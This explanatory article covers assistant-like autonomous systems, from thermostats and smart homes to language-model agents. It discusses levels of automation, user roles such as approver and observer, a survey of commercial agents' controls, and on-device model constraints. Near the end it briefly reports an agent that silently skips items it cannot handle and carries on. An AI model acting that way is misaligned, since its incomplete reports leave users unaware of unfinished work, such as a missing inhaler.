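# Deep learning in assistant-like autonomous systems: from human operator to partner in smart environments

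## What is an assistant-like autonomous system?

An assistant-like autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on a person's behalf without step-by-step direction. Examples include a thermostat that learns a household's habits, a robot vacuum cleaner, and a phone program that reads a calendar and books a taxi. "Autonomous" describes how much the system does without a person's involvement, which is separate from how capable it is. For example, a garden sprinkler wired to a moisture sensor has much more autonomy than an excellent translation program that waits for each sentence.

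Engineers usually describe such systems as a loop. The system senses (a thermometer reads 16 °C), interprets the reading (the bedroom is cold and nobody is in it), decides (the heater should go on now), acts, and then senses again to check the result. *TEACHING* (Bacciu, Akarmazyan and colleagues, 2021), which describes a European research project on self-adapting vehicles and aircraft systems, defines automation as running a process with minimum human assistance. Automation becomes autonomy once the human is out of the sensing, decision and actuation loop ("actuation" is acting through a motor, valve or switch). Applied strictly, this definition would exclude most household machines, because a person nearly always remains somewhere in the loop, for example by reporting that the room is too hot, so it is more useful to ask who carries out each step.

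### Warming a bedroom

A person might ask the system to "warm the bedroom before I get home". If the room is at 16 degrees, the person likes 20, and the heater adds two degrees an hour, the heater needs to be on at 4.30 for the person to come home to a warm room at 6.30.

With a fixed schedule, the person works this out once and sets a timer. They may have done so months ago, and the heater still comes on at 4.30, even on holidays. Turley, in *Development and evaluation of occupancy-aware HVAC control for residential building energy efficiency*, similarly criticizes constant and manually adjusted settings because they heat and cool a house whether or not anyone needs it.

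The person gives a phone a voice command to set the bedroom to 20 degrees. Software turns the sound into words, matches them to a command and sends it to the heater. The machine has taken over only the interpretation of speech. The person still has to know when they will be home and how slowly the room warms, and has to remember to speak at 4.30.

An agent can accept the request without being told the arrival time, the temperature or the starting time. It infers these from the phone's location, the calendar, past evenings and past settings. It then checks its plan. If the thermometer reads 17 at 5.30 instead of the expected 18, the room is warming at half the expected rate and will be two degrees short at 6.30, so the agent can switch on a second radiator or start earlier the next day.

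| Decision | Fixed schedule | Voice command | Agent that infers arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the room should be warm | Person | Person | Person |
| How warm | Person, in advance | Person, each time | Software, from past settings |
| When the person will be home | Person, in advance | Person, each time | Software |
| When heating starts | Person, in advance | Person, each time | Software |
| Whether the plan still fits the day | Nobody, until the person notices | Person | Software, then the person on arrival |

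The inferring version is older than it sounds. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier (1996) described one in *The Neurothermostat*, a controller that switches a home's furnace on or off. Because heat arrives well after the decision to make it, the controller needs two predictions: when people will be in, and how the house and furnace will respond. At each time step it searches for the sequence of on and off decisions with the lowest expected cost, where

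expected cost = expected cost of energy + expected cost of discomfort.

Adding energy costs to discomfort requires putting a price on discomfort. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the person comes home at 5.30 instead of 6.30, and that starting the heater an hour earlier costs an extra 20 cents. Starting early is worthwhile only if avoiding an hour in a chilly room is worth more than about 67 cents (20 divided by 0.3). Someone has to set that price before the software can compare the two options. A resident who sets a timer judges it by feel. With an agent, whoever wrote the software may set it, so the decision can pass from the resident to a manufacturer rather than to the machine.

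Residents might give these decisions up to avoid programming the house. In *The Neural Network House*, Mozer blamed the poor record of home automation partly on programming, because typical residents do not want to program even a video recorder. He proposed a house that programs itself by monitoring how its residents live, so that their behavior in effect serves as training data and they no longer have to write instructions.

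### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each layer of the formula multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, passes each sum through a simple curve and sends the results to the next layer. "Deep" learning uses many layers. One network in Mozer's house used the time of day and recent motion, door and sound signals to estimate the probability that each zone would become occupied in the next two seconds.

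Nobody writes the rule that connects a noise in the hall to a light in the bedroom. Training finds it. Gupta (2021), in *Modern Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, describes training as the search for the parameters that make the error on the training examples smallest. The network processes an example, and the training program compares the output with the right answer and works out, for each parameter, how a small change would affect the error. It then nudges every parameter a little way downhill:

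new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope of the error.

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the network's parameters. After enough examples, the errors become small, ideally on new cases as well as the training examples. Inference is using the trained network to produce an answer from new sensor readings. Some systems continue to adjust their parameters during use, but many leave them fixed.

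A language model is a neural network that produces text or commands and is trained on text, and often on images and sound. Its basic training task is to predict the next fragment of a text, and it writes by adding one fragment at a time. In the bedroom example, it turns a loosely worded sentence into a command the heater can execute. It isn't needed for the heating calculation, which the 1996 controller could already do.

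A language model on its own can only produce output. An agent connects a language model to tools or devices and takes several steps towards a goal. For example, the model produces a command to read the calendar, ordinary software runs the command, and the result goes back into the model as more text. The model then produces the next command, perhaps one for the heater. This is the sense-to-act loop again, with a language model interpreting and deciding. People can also set limits in the ordinary software, for instance by making it reject any heater setting above 25 degrees, whatever the model outputs.

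### What makes an environment smart

A smart environment is a home, car, ward or factory with connected sensors and devices that software can read and control. Despite the name, it doesn't need to be very intelligent. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, pointed out in 1991 that a computer can usefully adapt its behaviour based only on which room it is in, without artificial intelligence. His paper *The Computer for the 21st Century* described offices in which doors opened only to the right badge and telephone calls were forwarded to whichever room the recipient was in.

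The house that Mozer and colleagues worked in is a good early example of an assistant-like autonomous system in a home. It was a real residence with more than 75 sensors for temperature, light, sound, motion and other conditions, and its software controlled the air and water heating, lighting and ventilation.

In a car, the system can also sense the passengers. Bacciu and colleagues describe a plan to estimate people's physical, emotional and cognitive state from wearable and built-in sensors, and to adapt the machine's behaviour to it. They chose sensors over questions because repeated requests for feedback typically cause people to stop using a system.

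*Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (Rogers, 2006) lists hospitals among the places where researchers have installed sensors to detect trends and anomalies. A pressure sensor in a mattress might register that a frail patient is getting up, and software might then page a nurse. The machine senses and interprets the movement but leaves the nurse to act on it. In a factory, a robot arm might hold a part steady while a worker fastens it, with a camera that stops the arm when a hand comes too close.

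Bacciu and colleagues describe the passenger in an autonomous vehicle as a passive end-user and the assembly-line worker as an active cooperator towards a shared goal. Much of the same technology could serve both.

### The person's role, from 1960 onwards

The hope that the person would be an active cooperator goes back at least to J. C. R. Licklider, who studied his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would do the clerical work between decisions.

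Licklider also saw that such a partnership would require people to instruct computers as they instruct each other, by giving them a goal to reach rather than a course to follow. "Heater on at 4.30" is a course, while "warm the bedroom before I get home" is a goal. An agent that can act on such a goal meets one of his requirements. He expected people to supply the goals "at least in the early years", but thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work.

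Gupta argues that deep learning already satisfies Licklider's criteria to varying degrees. The argument is weakest on the division of labour. Gupta describes the human's share as collecting data, preparing it and configuring the network, but developers do that work, not the person whose bedroom the system heats. Gupta also concedes that a system can meet every criterion and still fall short of symbiosis.

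Weiser wanted computers to be less noticeable than a partner. His ubiquitous computing would put hundreds of them in a room and let people use them without noticing, as a driver uses a car's 22 motors without thinking about them. In his best-known scenario, a woman named Sal stirs in bed, and her alarm clock detects this and offers her coffee. She mumbles "yes", which is one of only two words the clock recognises, the other being "no". This reduces Sal's role to accepting or refusing, which Weiser considered a gain because it left her attention free for other things. He worried more about privacy, because a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room.

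European research policy took up the idea about ten years later under the name ambient intelligence, which Sleep (2001), in *Ambient Intelligence*, called essentially an elaboration of Weiser's vision. The vision was meant to guide research in the European Union's information-society programme, which CORDIS's *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6* put at 3.6 billion euros. Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001), in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, worked with 35 experts to imagine ordinary life in such surroundings. In one scenario, an office worker named Dimitrios wears a digital double that answers his calls in his own voice, stalls his wife until it rates her call as pressing, and withholds his identity from a stranger who needs medicine. Dimitrios did some of the initial programming himself and meant to keep it up to date but never has, which the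 scenario treats as confidence. The experts were warier in their recommendations. They wanted the off-switch within reach because such technology could easily come to feel like "them controlling us".

The results were modest. Rogers compared Sal to a Victorian aristocrat with invisible servants, and doubted that software could replace the servants, because people's reasons and routines vary too much for sensors to pin down. As an example of how little had been achieved, she cited an IBM project whose showpiece was a television that turned on when someone made eye contact with it. She wanted "proactive people" instead, with technology that engages them in what they are doing, and she asked how designers should decide which activities to leave to humans. José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010), in *Ambient Intelligence*, found a persistent gap between promise and achievement after ten years. Their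 most instructive case is the car navigator. They argue that drivers accepted it once it responded to a missed turn by quickly working out a new route instead of reprimanding the driver. The driver can depart from the planned route, and the machine's checking step detects the change so that the route can be updated.

These criticisms predate modern language models, so they are poor evidence about what software can infer now. But Rogers's question about what to leave to people applies however capable the software is. The connected devices did spread. By the 21st anniversary of Weiser's article, Abowd argued in *What next, Ubicomp?* that ubiquitous computing no longer made sense as a niche research topic because it had become an agenda for most of computing.

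The first assistants to reach ordinary homes handled requests more literally than Dimitrios's double. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon began selling its Echo speaker, with the assistant Alexa, in 2014. These assistants mostly matched a spoken request to one of a set of prepared commands, such as playing music, setting a timer or turning off a device. The person was again an operator, who planned the task and directed each step, but by voice instead of by switch. Assistants built on language models accept vaguer requests and can work out several steps from them, so the person has only to state the goal and perhaps approve the plan.

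It is less clear whether that makes the person a partner or mainly a supervisor. Partners share the planning and the work, and each can hand tasks to the other. A supervisor sets the goal and then approves, watches or interrupts. Licklider had already noticed a worse role than either in automated systems where people kept mainly the functions that engineers had failed to automate, and helped the machine more than it helped them. He suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for these systems. A resident whose heating system prompts them only to confirm an arrival time or clear an error is close to that role.

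## What separates an operator, a supervisor and a partner?

A resident who taps "yes" when the heating system proposes an arrival time still has some control over the heating, but much less than one who sets the timer. Researchers have tried to put such differences on a scale since the 1970s. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who reviewed how people remotely control submersible vehicles and their arms and sensors in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They looked particularly at supervisory control, where a person oversees a partly autonomous machine without steering every movement. Their scale has ten levels, from a machine that gives no help to one that ignores the person altogether.

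The table lists the levels roughly as Cummings (2014) does in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* and adds a household's hay fever tablets as an example.

| Level | What the computer does | Hay fever tablets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Someone finds the packet empty and goes to the shop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Shows every brand the pharmacy sells |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Shows three brands |
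| 4 | Suggests one | Shows one brand |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Orders after a tap on "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Orders at six o'clock unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Orders and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Orders and keeps a record for anyone who looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Orders, and the software settles whether to send a message |
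| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Orders, and accepts no instructions |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important for a household. If the person is asleep or has left the phone in another room, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system orders the tablets anyway. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

According to Cummings, engineers took to lists like this because many control engineers see the human as a disturbance that good design would remove, and they want clear rules for deciding how much of the human's role to keep. The levels at least gave them a language for debating that question. Nobody had meant the levels as rigid design criteria, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

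A single number for the level of automation can lump together very different machines. One household might have a cabinet that counts its tablets and forecasts when they will run out but leaves all the buying to a person. Another might have a monthly delivery that arrives whether or not anyone has taken a tablet. It is hard to say which household is more automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separately rates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The cabinet rates high on the first two functions and at the bottom on the last two, while the delivery gathers and analyses nothing but acts automatically every month.

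Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its effect on people, because automation changes what people do rather than just replacing it. They look first at mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. For example, a family whose cabinet does the counting may stop looking at the shelf and miss that half the packets are out of date. They then consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

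Cummings also considers uncertainty. She borrows a scheme from Jens Rasmussen, who sorted human behaviour into practised skills, rules, and reasoning from knowledge, and she adds expertise above all three. Machines do best at routine tasks with reliable sensors, and people do best where much is unknown. Counting tablets is close to a skill. "Reorder when a week's supply is left" is a rule. Deciding whether a new rash means that somebody should stop taking the tablets requires knowledge, and possibly expertise. Computer vision was much weaker when she wrote, so her examples of what machines cannot see have aged, but her point about missing information has aged less. Even a route planner that calculates well will send the driver into the queue behind an accident if it has no data about the accident.

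### Five roles and a medicine cabinet

The ten levels describe how a decision passes in one direction, from person to machine. They do not cover two parties who pass work back and forth, and Cummings reports that critics have made the same complaint about such scales in general. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from the person instead and describes five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

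They illustrate all five roles with a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. Another example is a household that uses blood pressure tablets and an inhaler on prescription, and buys hay fever tablets and children's painkiller without one. Its agent can check a camera in the medicine cabinet, use the pharmacy's website and pay with a stored card. In all five roles, the request is "keep our medicines stocked".

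An operator controls both the plan and every action in it. The operator decides what to check, what to buy and when, and calls on the agent for particular jobs, such as reading the small print on a label or filling in an order form. The agent may point out that only four hay fever tablets are left, but it doesn't choose a brand for the operator or buy anything until the operator approves.

The collaborator role involves a shared plan, which the agent drafts (count the packets, request the repeat prescriptions, order the rest) and the person edits. If the doctor mentioned changing the inhaler, for example, the person might take over that item and ring the surgery while the agent orders the painkiller. Both work from a list that shows what each has done. If the agent puts the wrong strength in the basket, the person can correct it or take over the whole order, and the agent can hand a job back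 when it gets stuck. Feng and colleagues treat this two-way transfer of control as essential to the role.

A person acting as a consultant advises the agent, which does most of the planning and nearly all the work. The agent might ask whether the child prefers syrup or tablets, or whether anyone is going away in August. The person can pause the agent and request changes to what it has already done. They may not be able to edit the basket by hand, so they would have to ask the agent for a different syrup and wait for it to make the change.

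The approver has an even smaller role. Before the agent starts, the person can set conditions, such as "ask me before buying anything on prescription". The agent then chooses the pharmacy, the brands and the delivery date. It displays its plan but doesn't invite comments. It stops only when it can't continue by itself, needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval. At an approval step, the person might see a basket of five items for £34 and choose yes or no. If the person says no, the agent offers alternatives. Feng and colleagues recommend this arrangement for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm, so it suits buying hay fever tablets better than buying the inhaler.

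An observer can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch. If the agent starts ordering the wrong inhaler, the switch will stop that order, but it will also stop the order for blood pressure tablets. The person could still cancel the inhaler by ringing the pharmacy, but not through the agent. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think these agents might be justified where human interference would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world, but managing a family's medicines meets neither condition.

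Operators in this scheme direct the work, much as people always have with machines. Consultants, approvers and observers are all supervisors, each with less to do than the one before. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) observed that automation had created more and more jobs of this sort, with very high responsibility and very little work. Only the collaborator is a partner in the full sense, because only a collaborator can both give work to the agent and take work from it.

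The boundaries between these roles are less sharp than the labels suggest. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as an agent that needs none, so the difference between an approver and an observer depends on how carefully people approve. Their roles also omit a distinction in the 1978 list, between a system that waits for permission and one that acts unless someone objects by a deadline. The person responding is roughly an approver in both cases, but if they don't look at their phone, only the second system will go ahead, which could change which medicines they receive.

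### Can a developer choose how autonomous an agent is?

Feng and colleagues claim that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has without changing its capability or surroundings. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps checking with its user has more agency and less autonomy.

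The claim is right when the aim is less autonomy. A developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each purchase, because ordinary software can block the payment until someone taps "yes", just as it can cap a heater's setting. A developer could also give a poor agent more autonomy by removing every control except the off-switch, but the agent could then order the wrong inhaler. A sensible developer would therefore consider an agent's capability when deciding how much autonomy to give it, even though any amount is technically possible.

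The roles in between are harder to set by design alone. An approver's agent has to stop before consequential actions, and a consultant's agent has to ask when the person knows something useful. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions. A developer can list some of these cases in advance, such as anything on prescription. But suppose the usual children's painkiller is out of stock and the pharmacy offers one at double the strength. If no rule covers this, the agent will ask only if the model is capable of recognising that the change matters. If it misses the change, the agent acts with more autonomy than its designer intended.

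The assisted evaluation, a test of autonomy proposed by Feng and colleagues, has the same problem. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, T, it counts as an observer-level agent. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent reaches T. The help it needed in that last round determines its level.

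Suppose the medicine agent can ask for help but will go ahead without it. It gets 70 per cent of orders right alone, 92 per cent with approvals, and 97 per cent with both approvals and advice. It is an approver-level agent if T is 90 per cent and a consultant-level agent if T is 95 per cent. If a better model gets 93 per cent right alone and nothing else changes, the agent becomes observer-level when T is 90 per cent, even though the household has the same buttons as before.

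The evaluation would detect some design choices, since an agent that always waits for approval will make no progress in a round without a user. But it would mostly measure how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on capability. Feng and colleagues partly concede the link between autonomy and capability elsewhere. They want outside bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and would require developers to renew the certificate after changing the model or tools, because such a change can alter how the agent deals with its user. Their claim that autonomy is separate from capability is sound for controls that ordinary software enforces, but much weaker for those that rely on the agent's own judgement about when to ask.

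### Thirty agents on the market

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rougher test of the same claim by applying the five roles to 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, phone or desktop, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. To be included, an agent had to be general-purpose, be usable without software engineering skills, and reach at least the collaborator level. Kevin Feng worked on both papers, so the Index isn't an independent check on the scheme. The annotators relied on public documents, websites and demos, and didn't run experiments on how the agents behave.

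Chat assistants, which carry out a set of actions and then wait for the next message, were placed between operator and consultant. Browser agents were placed at approver or observer level. On the business platforms, an employee who builds an agent works as an operator or collaborator, laying out its steps on a visual canvas, but the finished agent often runs at consultant to observer level. An incoming email or a database change can trigger it, with nobody involved while it works.

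Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Products built on these similar models leave people with very different amounts of control, which supports Feng and colleagues' claim fairly well. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, once started, proceeds without asking for such approval. Even a single product can span several roles as its use ranges from ordinary chat to long research tasks, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions. The comparison isn't controlled, because the products also differ in their tools and in the jobs people give them.

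With five of the 30 agents, the user has little chance to step in or change course after sending a request until the agent finishes. Two of the five are browser agents, Comet and Browser Use.

Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously and have no documented stop option, although they may have one that isn't documented. Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. The household with the wrong painkiller in its basket could swap the bottle by steering the agent, but stopping the agent would leave it with no painkiller.

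These figures describe software on computers and phones at one date, and several of the products have probably changed since. The Index didn't cover speakers, appliances or household robots. But a home assistant that orders medicines through a website would do much the same work as a browser agent, so browser agents are the most relevant group here. Of the types that people use directly, they give users the least control.

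### What a partner would need

A collaborator's controls make partnership possible but don't guarantee it, since two people can share a list and still get in each other's way. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes what software would need to work as a member of a team. Four of its requirements concern the difference between a partner and a supervised machine.

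Partnership begins with a commitment to the joint task. People who work together agree to do so, usually tacitly, and use small signals to show that they are still taking part or are dropping out. They also acknowledge messages, show how they have understood them, and signal when they are getting ready to act. Two parents do this without thinking of it as a protocol when one offers to fetch the inhaler, the other asks whether that means the blue one, and the first nods.

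Mutual predictability means that each party can anticipate what the other will do. Directability means that each can change what the other is doing when circumstances require it. Common ground is the knowledge they share and know they share, such as which inhaler is for emergencies. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argues that coordination depends on people being able to predict one another, which they can do only because of what they have in common.

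*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already set a more modest standard of observability and directability. People should be able to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need. A designer can provide both without giving the machine any understanding of the person. The 2004 requirements are more demanding because they apply in both directions.

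Cummings describes a case that falls between the two standards. In 2009, a US Airways captain whose engines had failed judged that he could not safely reach an airport and decided to ditch in the Hudson River. In an Airbus A320 without engine power, the flight computers trim the aircraft, calculate the ideal glide speed and adjust the pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. Cummings argues that this mutual support played a critical part in the outcome. The captain could predict and direct the computers, and they did their part better than he could have. But they had no representation of why he was heading for a river, and could not have proposed or questioned the decision. They therefore met the 2002 standard for good team players, but would count as a very good tool under the 2004 standard.

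### The dispute over the word "teammate"

People readily accept the idea of a computer as a teammate. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) describe a laboratory experiment with 56 participants. The researchers told some participants that they and the computer depended on each other for the result, and gave others only a shared team identity with it. Participants who believed in this mutual dependence came to see themselves and the computer as a team, became more open to its influence and went along with its information more often. A shared identity alone did not have these effects.

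Eleven years later, Clifford Nass and Victoria Groom challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. They compared robots with the qualities that research on human teams has found a good member needs, and concluded that robots lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self. Without these, they argued, robots may prove untrustworthy, and people will then reject them from the team. They recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots. This is compatible with Nass's earlier position, since people may accept a machine as a teammate after a few words from an experimenter but may lose patience when it cannot do what teammates do.

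Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects for a different reason. He thinks the teammate metaphor misleads designers by encouraging them to imitate a human colleague when they could be building a powerful tool with a responsible person clearly in control. He also rejects an assumption behind the ten levels, that more automation must mean less human control, and argues that both can be high. A digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

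Researchers in "human-autonomy teaming", the study of people and autonomous systems that work on the same task, have answers to both objections. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, treats a good machine teammate as a goal not yet achieved. He has estimated operators' mental workload from physiological and behavioural data, so that a system can offer help when a person is struggling. He also studied the dialogue between two fighter pilots to develop software that monitors their common ground and coaches them. None of this requires a sense of self. It suggests that a machine can have a narrow but useful model of a person, which answers part of Groom and Nass's objection but not the part about trust.

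The field's answer to Shneiderman is that people and machines have to coordinate, whatever anyone calls them. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues make interdependence the central concern of design, asking what each party needs from the other to do its share. That question comes up constantly with an agent that requests prescriptions while its user is on the phone to the surgery, but rarely with a camera, because a camera doesn't do part of the job by itself. In their 2022 report on human-AI teaming, the US National Academies similarly argued for studying people and AI systems as teams because results depend on how well they coordinate. The committee was explicit that calling them a team doesn't make the machine the person's equal, and it argued that people should keep authority over the machine.

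Shneiderman can fairly reply that if the person keeps the authority and the responsibility, calling the system a "teammate" instead of a "tool" adds little except a false expectation. Legal responsibility is a separate question. The teaming researchers can respond that people form such expectations anyway, as the 1996 experiment suggests, so someone should study them.

The two camps want much the same machine, one whose workings people can see and whose actions they can change. They disagree largely about how the word "partner" affects people who hear it. It is probably harmless among researchers, and it has led them to study problems of handover and shared knowledge that the ten levels left out. It seems riskier on the box of a household product. The participants in 1996 deferred more to a computer because of what someone had told them about it, and a family choosing an inhaler shouldn't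 defer for that reason. Only experiments can show whether teams of people and machines do better work than either alone.

### How close current systems come

Current agents do best on directability. Most of the 30 agents in the Index have a documented way to pause or stop them, and collaborator-level products let the user take over mid-task. The five that users cannot easily steer fail this requirement.

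An agent's actions are less reliably visible. According to Staufer and colleagues, ten of the 30 agents provide detailed action traces and visible reasoning, and another six show summarised reasoning without detailed traces. For many business agents, public information doesn't make clear whether anyone can monitor an individual run.

Agents can predict people far better than people can predict agents. In the 1990s, Mozer's house could estimate which room its occupants were about to enter, and an agent with access to a calendar and years of purchases can forecast much more. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues that found substantial mismatches between what agents did and what users expected. Participants were unsure what the agents could do and what their own part was, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated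 to type a request because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". Lassiter and Bent partly blame the industry, because even leading companies emphasise different properties when they explain what an agent is.

Common ground extends only as far as the shared records. A shared list shows both parties that the painkiller has been ordered, but not that the doctor phoned this morning and told the patient to halve the dose of the blood pressure tablets. A spouse in the kitchen would have overheard the call. The agent will keep ordering the old strength until somebody tells it about the change, and the patient may reasonably assume that a system with a record of the appointment also has a record of what happened there. More capable models can generate better questions after an appointment, but the agent still depends on someone to answer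 them.

That leaves commitment, which a program cannot make in the human sense because it has no competing plans to give up for the task. Its maker may well have other goals, such as favoring a particular pharmacy. A designer can still build the outward part of the agreement, so that the agent acknowledges a request, shows how it has interpreted it, and reports when it cannot go on. Only some agents do this. The approver-level agent in Feng and colleagues' example ignores articles it cannot open and carries on with the rest, which hardly matters in a literature survey. If the medicine agent skipped an out-of-stock inhaler in the same way, the family would find out only when they noticed it was missing.

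## How does deep learning fit into small devices?

An agent that keeps a family's medicines stocked can run its language model on a chip in the home or on a company's server. The choice affects how fast it answers, whether it works when the broadband is down, and who holds a record of the family's prescriptions. A server has racks of processors, mains power and fans, while a phone has a few gigabytes of memory, a battery and no fan. Smart glasses have far less memory and battery capacity than a phone. Qu (2022), in *Enabling Deep Learning on Edge Devices*, gave the usual reasons for running networks on small devices despite these limits: the device doesn't have to send data to a server, so it can respond faster and more reliably and use less energy. Measurements from 2026 support some of these claims for language models, but mostly not the claim about energy.

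### Memory, bandwidth and heat

A network's weights take up memory in proportion to their number and precision. For example, 1.5 billion weights take up 3 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, but 0.75 GB at 4 bits each. A model of this size is small compared with those on servers, but 3 GB is a lot for a phone with 8 GB of memory that must also hold the operating system and any open apps. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, wanted to compare eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They found in preliminary tests that cheaper phones could not run them reliably, so they had to use a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, one of the most expensive phones on sale.

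Fitting the model into memory isn't enough. For each token that a language model writes (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read essentially every weight from main memory, because its own fast memory holds only a few megabytes. This gives a simple ceiling:

highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read per second. At 50 GB/s, a 3 GB model can write at most about 17 tokens a second and a 0.75 GB model about 67, however quickly the processor does arithmetic.

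The ceiling is fairly realistic. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured 57 to 60 GB/s on the main processor of a Xiaomi 15 phone. At 4 bits, that allows about 76 to 80 tokens a second for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an Alibaba model with about 1.5 billion weights. The fastest software they tried reached 53.9. Part of the gap is due to extra reading. A real 4-bit file is larger than calculated, and the processor also has to reread its stored results for earlier tokens, which grow as the text gets longer.

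The same reasoning applies to much weaker hardware. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, to find some that could run inside a robot that helps students study. Their speeds ranged from 0.6 to 8.7 tokens a second. But multiplying each model's file size by its speed gives roughly 2.5 to 4 GB/s for 24 of the 25, which suggests that reading the weights limited the speed of nearly all of them.

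The third limit is power. A 0.6 watt-hour battery, about what fits in the arm of a pair of glasses, lasts 36 minutes at 1 watt and 60 hours at 10 milliwatts. Ehsani and colleagues measured about 50 joules for a short summary by their smallest model and over 300 for one by their largest. The glasses battery holds 2,160 joules, enough for about 43 summaries by the smallest model or seven by the largest if the microphone and radio used no power. A phone battery of about 19 watt-hours could power more than 200 summaries by the largest model.

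Nearly all of this energy becomes heat, which a device without a fan can lose only through its case. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by Huawei researchers, reports that the back of a high-end phone running a model at top speed can pass 42 °C, the study's limit for comfort, within 100 seconds and 45 °C within 200. Glasses have less surface to release heat, and they rest against the face, so heat probably limits them sooner.

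### Rounding the weights

Quantisation, the most widely used remedy, stores each weight as a small whole number. A group of weights shares a scale, s, and software converts each weight w like this:

q = round(w ÷ s), and later, restored weight = s × q.

With 4 bits, q can run from −7 to 7 in the common symmetric version, so the software sets s to the largest weight in the group (ignoring its sign) divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.42, s is 0.06. Dividing a weight of 0.13 by 0.06 gives about 2.17, which rounds to 2, and the processor later restores it as 0.12. The error is 0.01, and no weight in this group can be off by more than 0.03.

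If the group also contains one weight of 4.2, the scale rises to 0.6 and 0.13 rounds to zero. Most formats use small groups, each with its own scale, because one outlier can make the small weights in its group round to zero. If 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, the scale adds half a bit per weight, which is one reason real files are larger than the simple arithmetic gives.

Ehsani and colleagues compared two 4-bit formats. One keeps the most sensitive parts of the network at 6 bits. The other looks up each weight in a shared table of values, after a calibration run has identified the weights that matter most. The second format always took less memory, but it was slightly slower and used slightly more energy because the processor had to look up the weights. Choosing a smaller model saved far more energy than switching formats.

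Weights are easier to round than activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. Weights don't change after training, so there is plenty of time to process them, whereas activations are different for every input. Rounding activations as well makes the arithmetic much less demanding, but the scale has to suit values that are not yet known. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quant.npu* that the specialised processors in phones work best with scales fixed in advance, because finding the largest value for each input takes extra steps. These processors also work best with one scale for a whole block of activations. Cai and colleagues give an example in which 262,144 values share a scale, so a single outlier can make the rounding less accurate for many of them.

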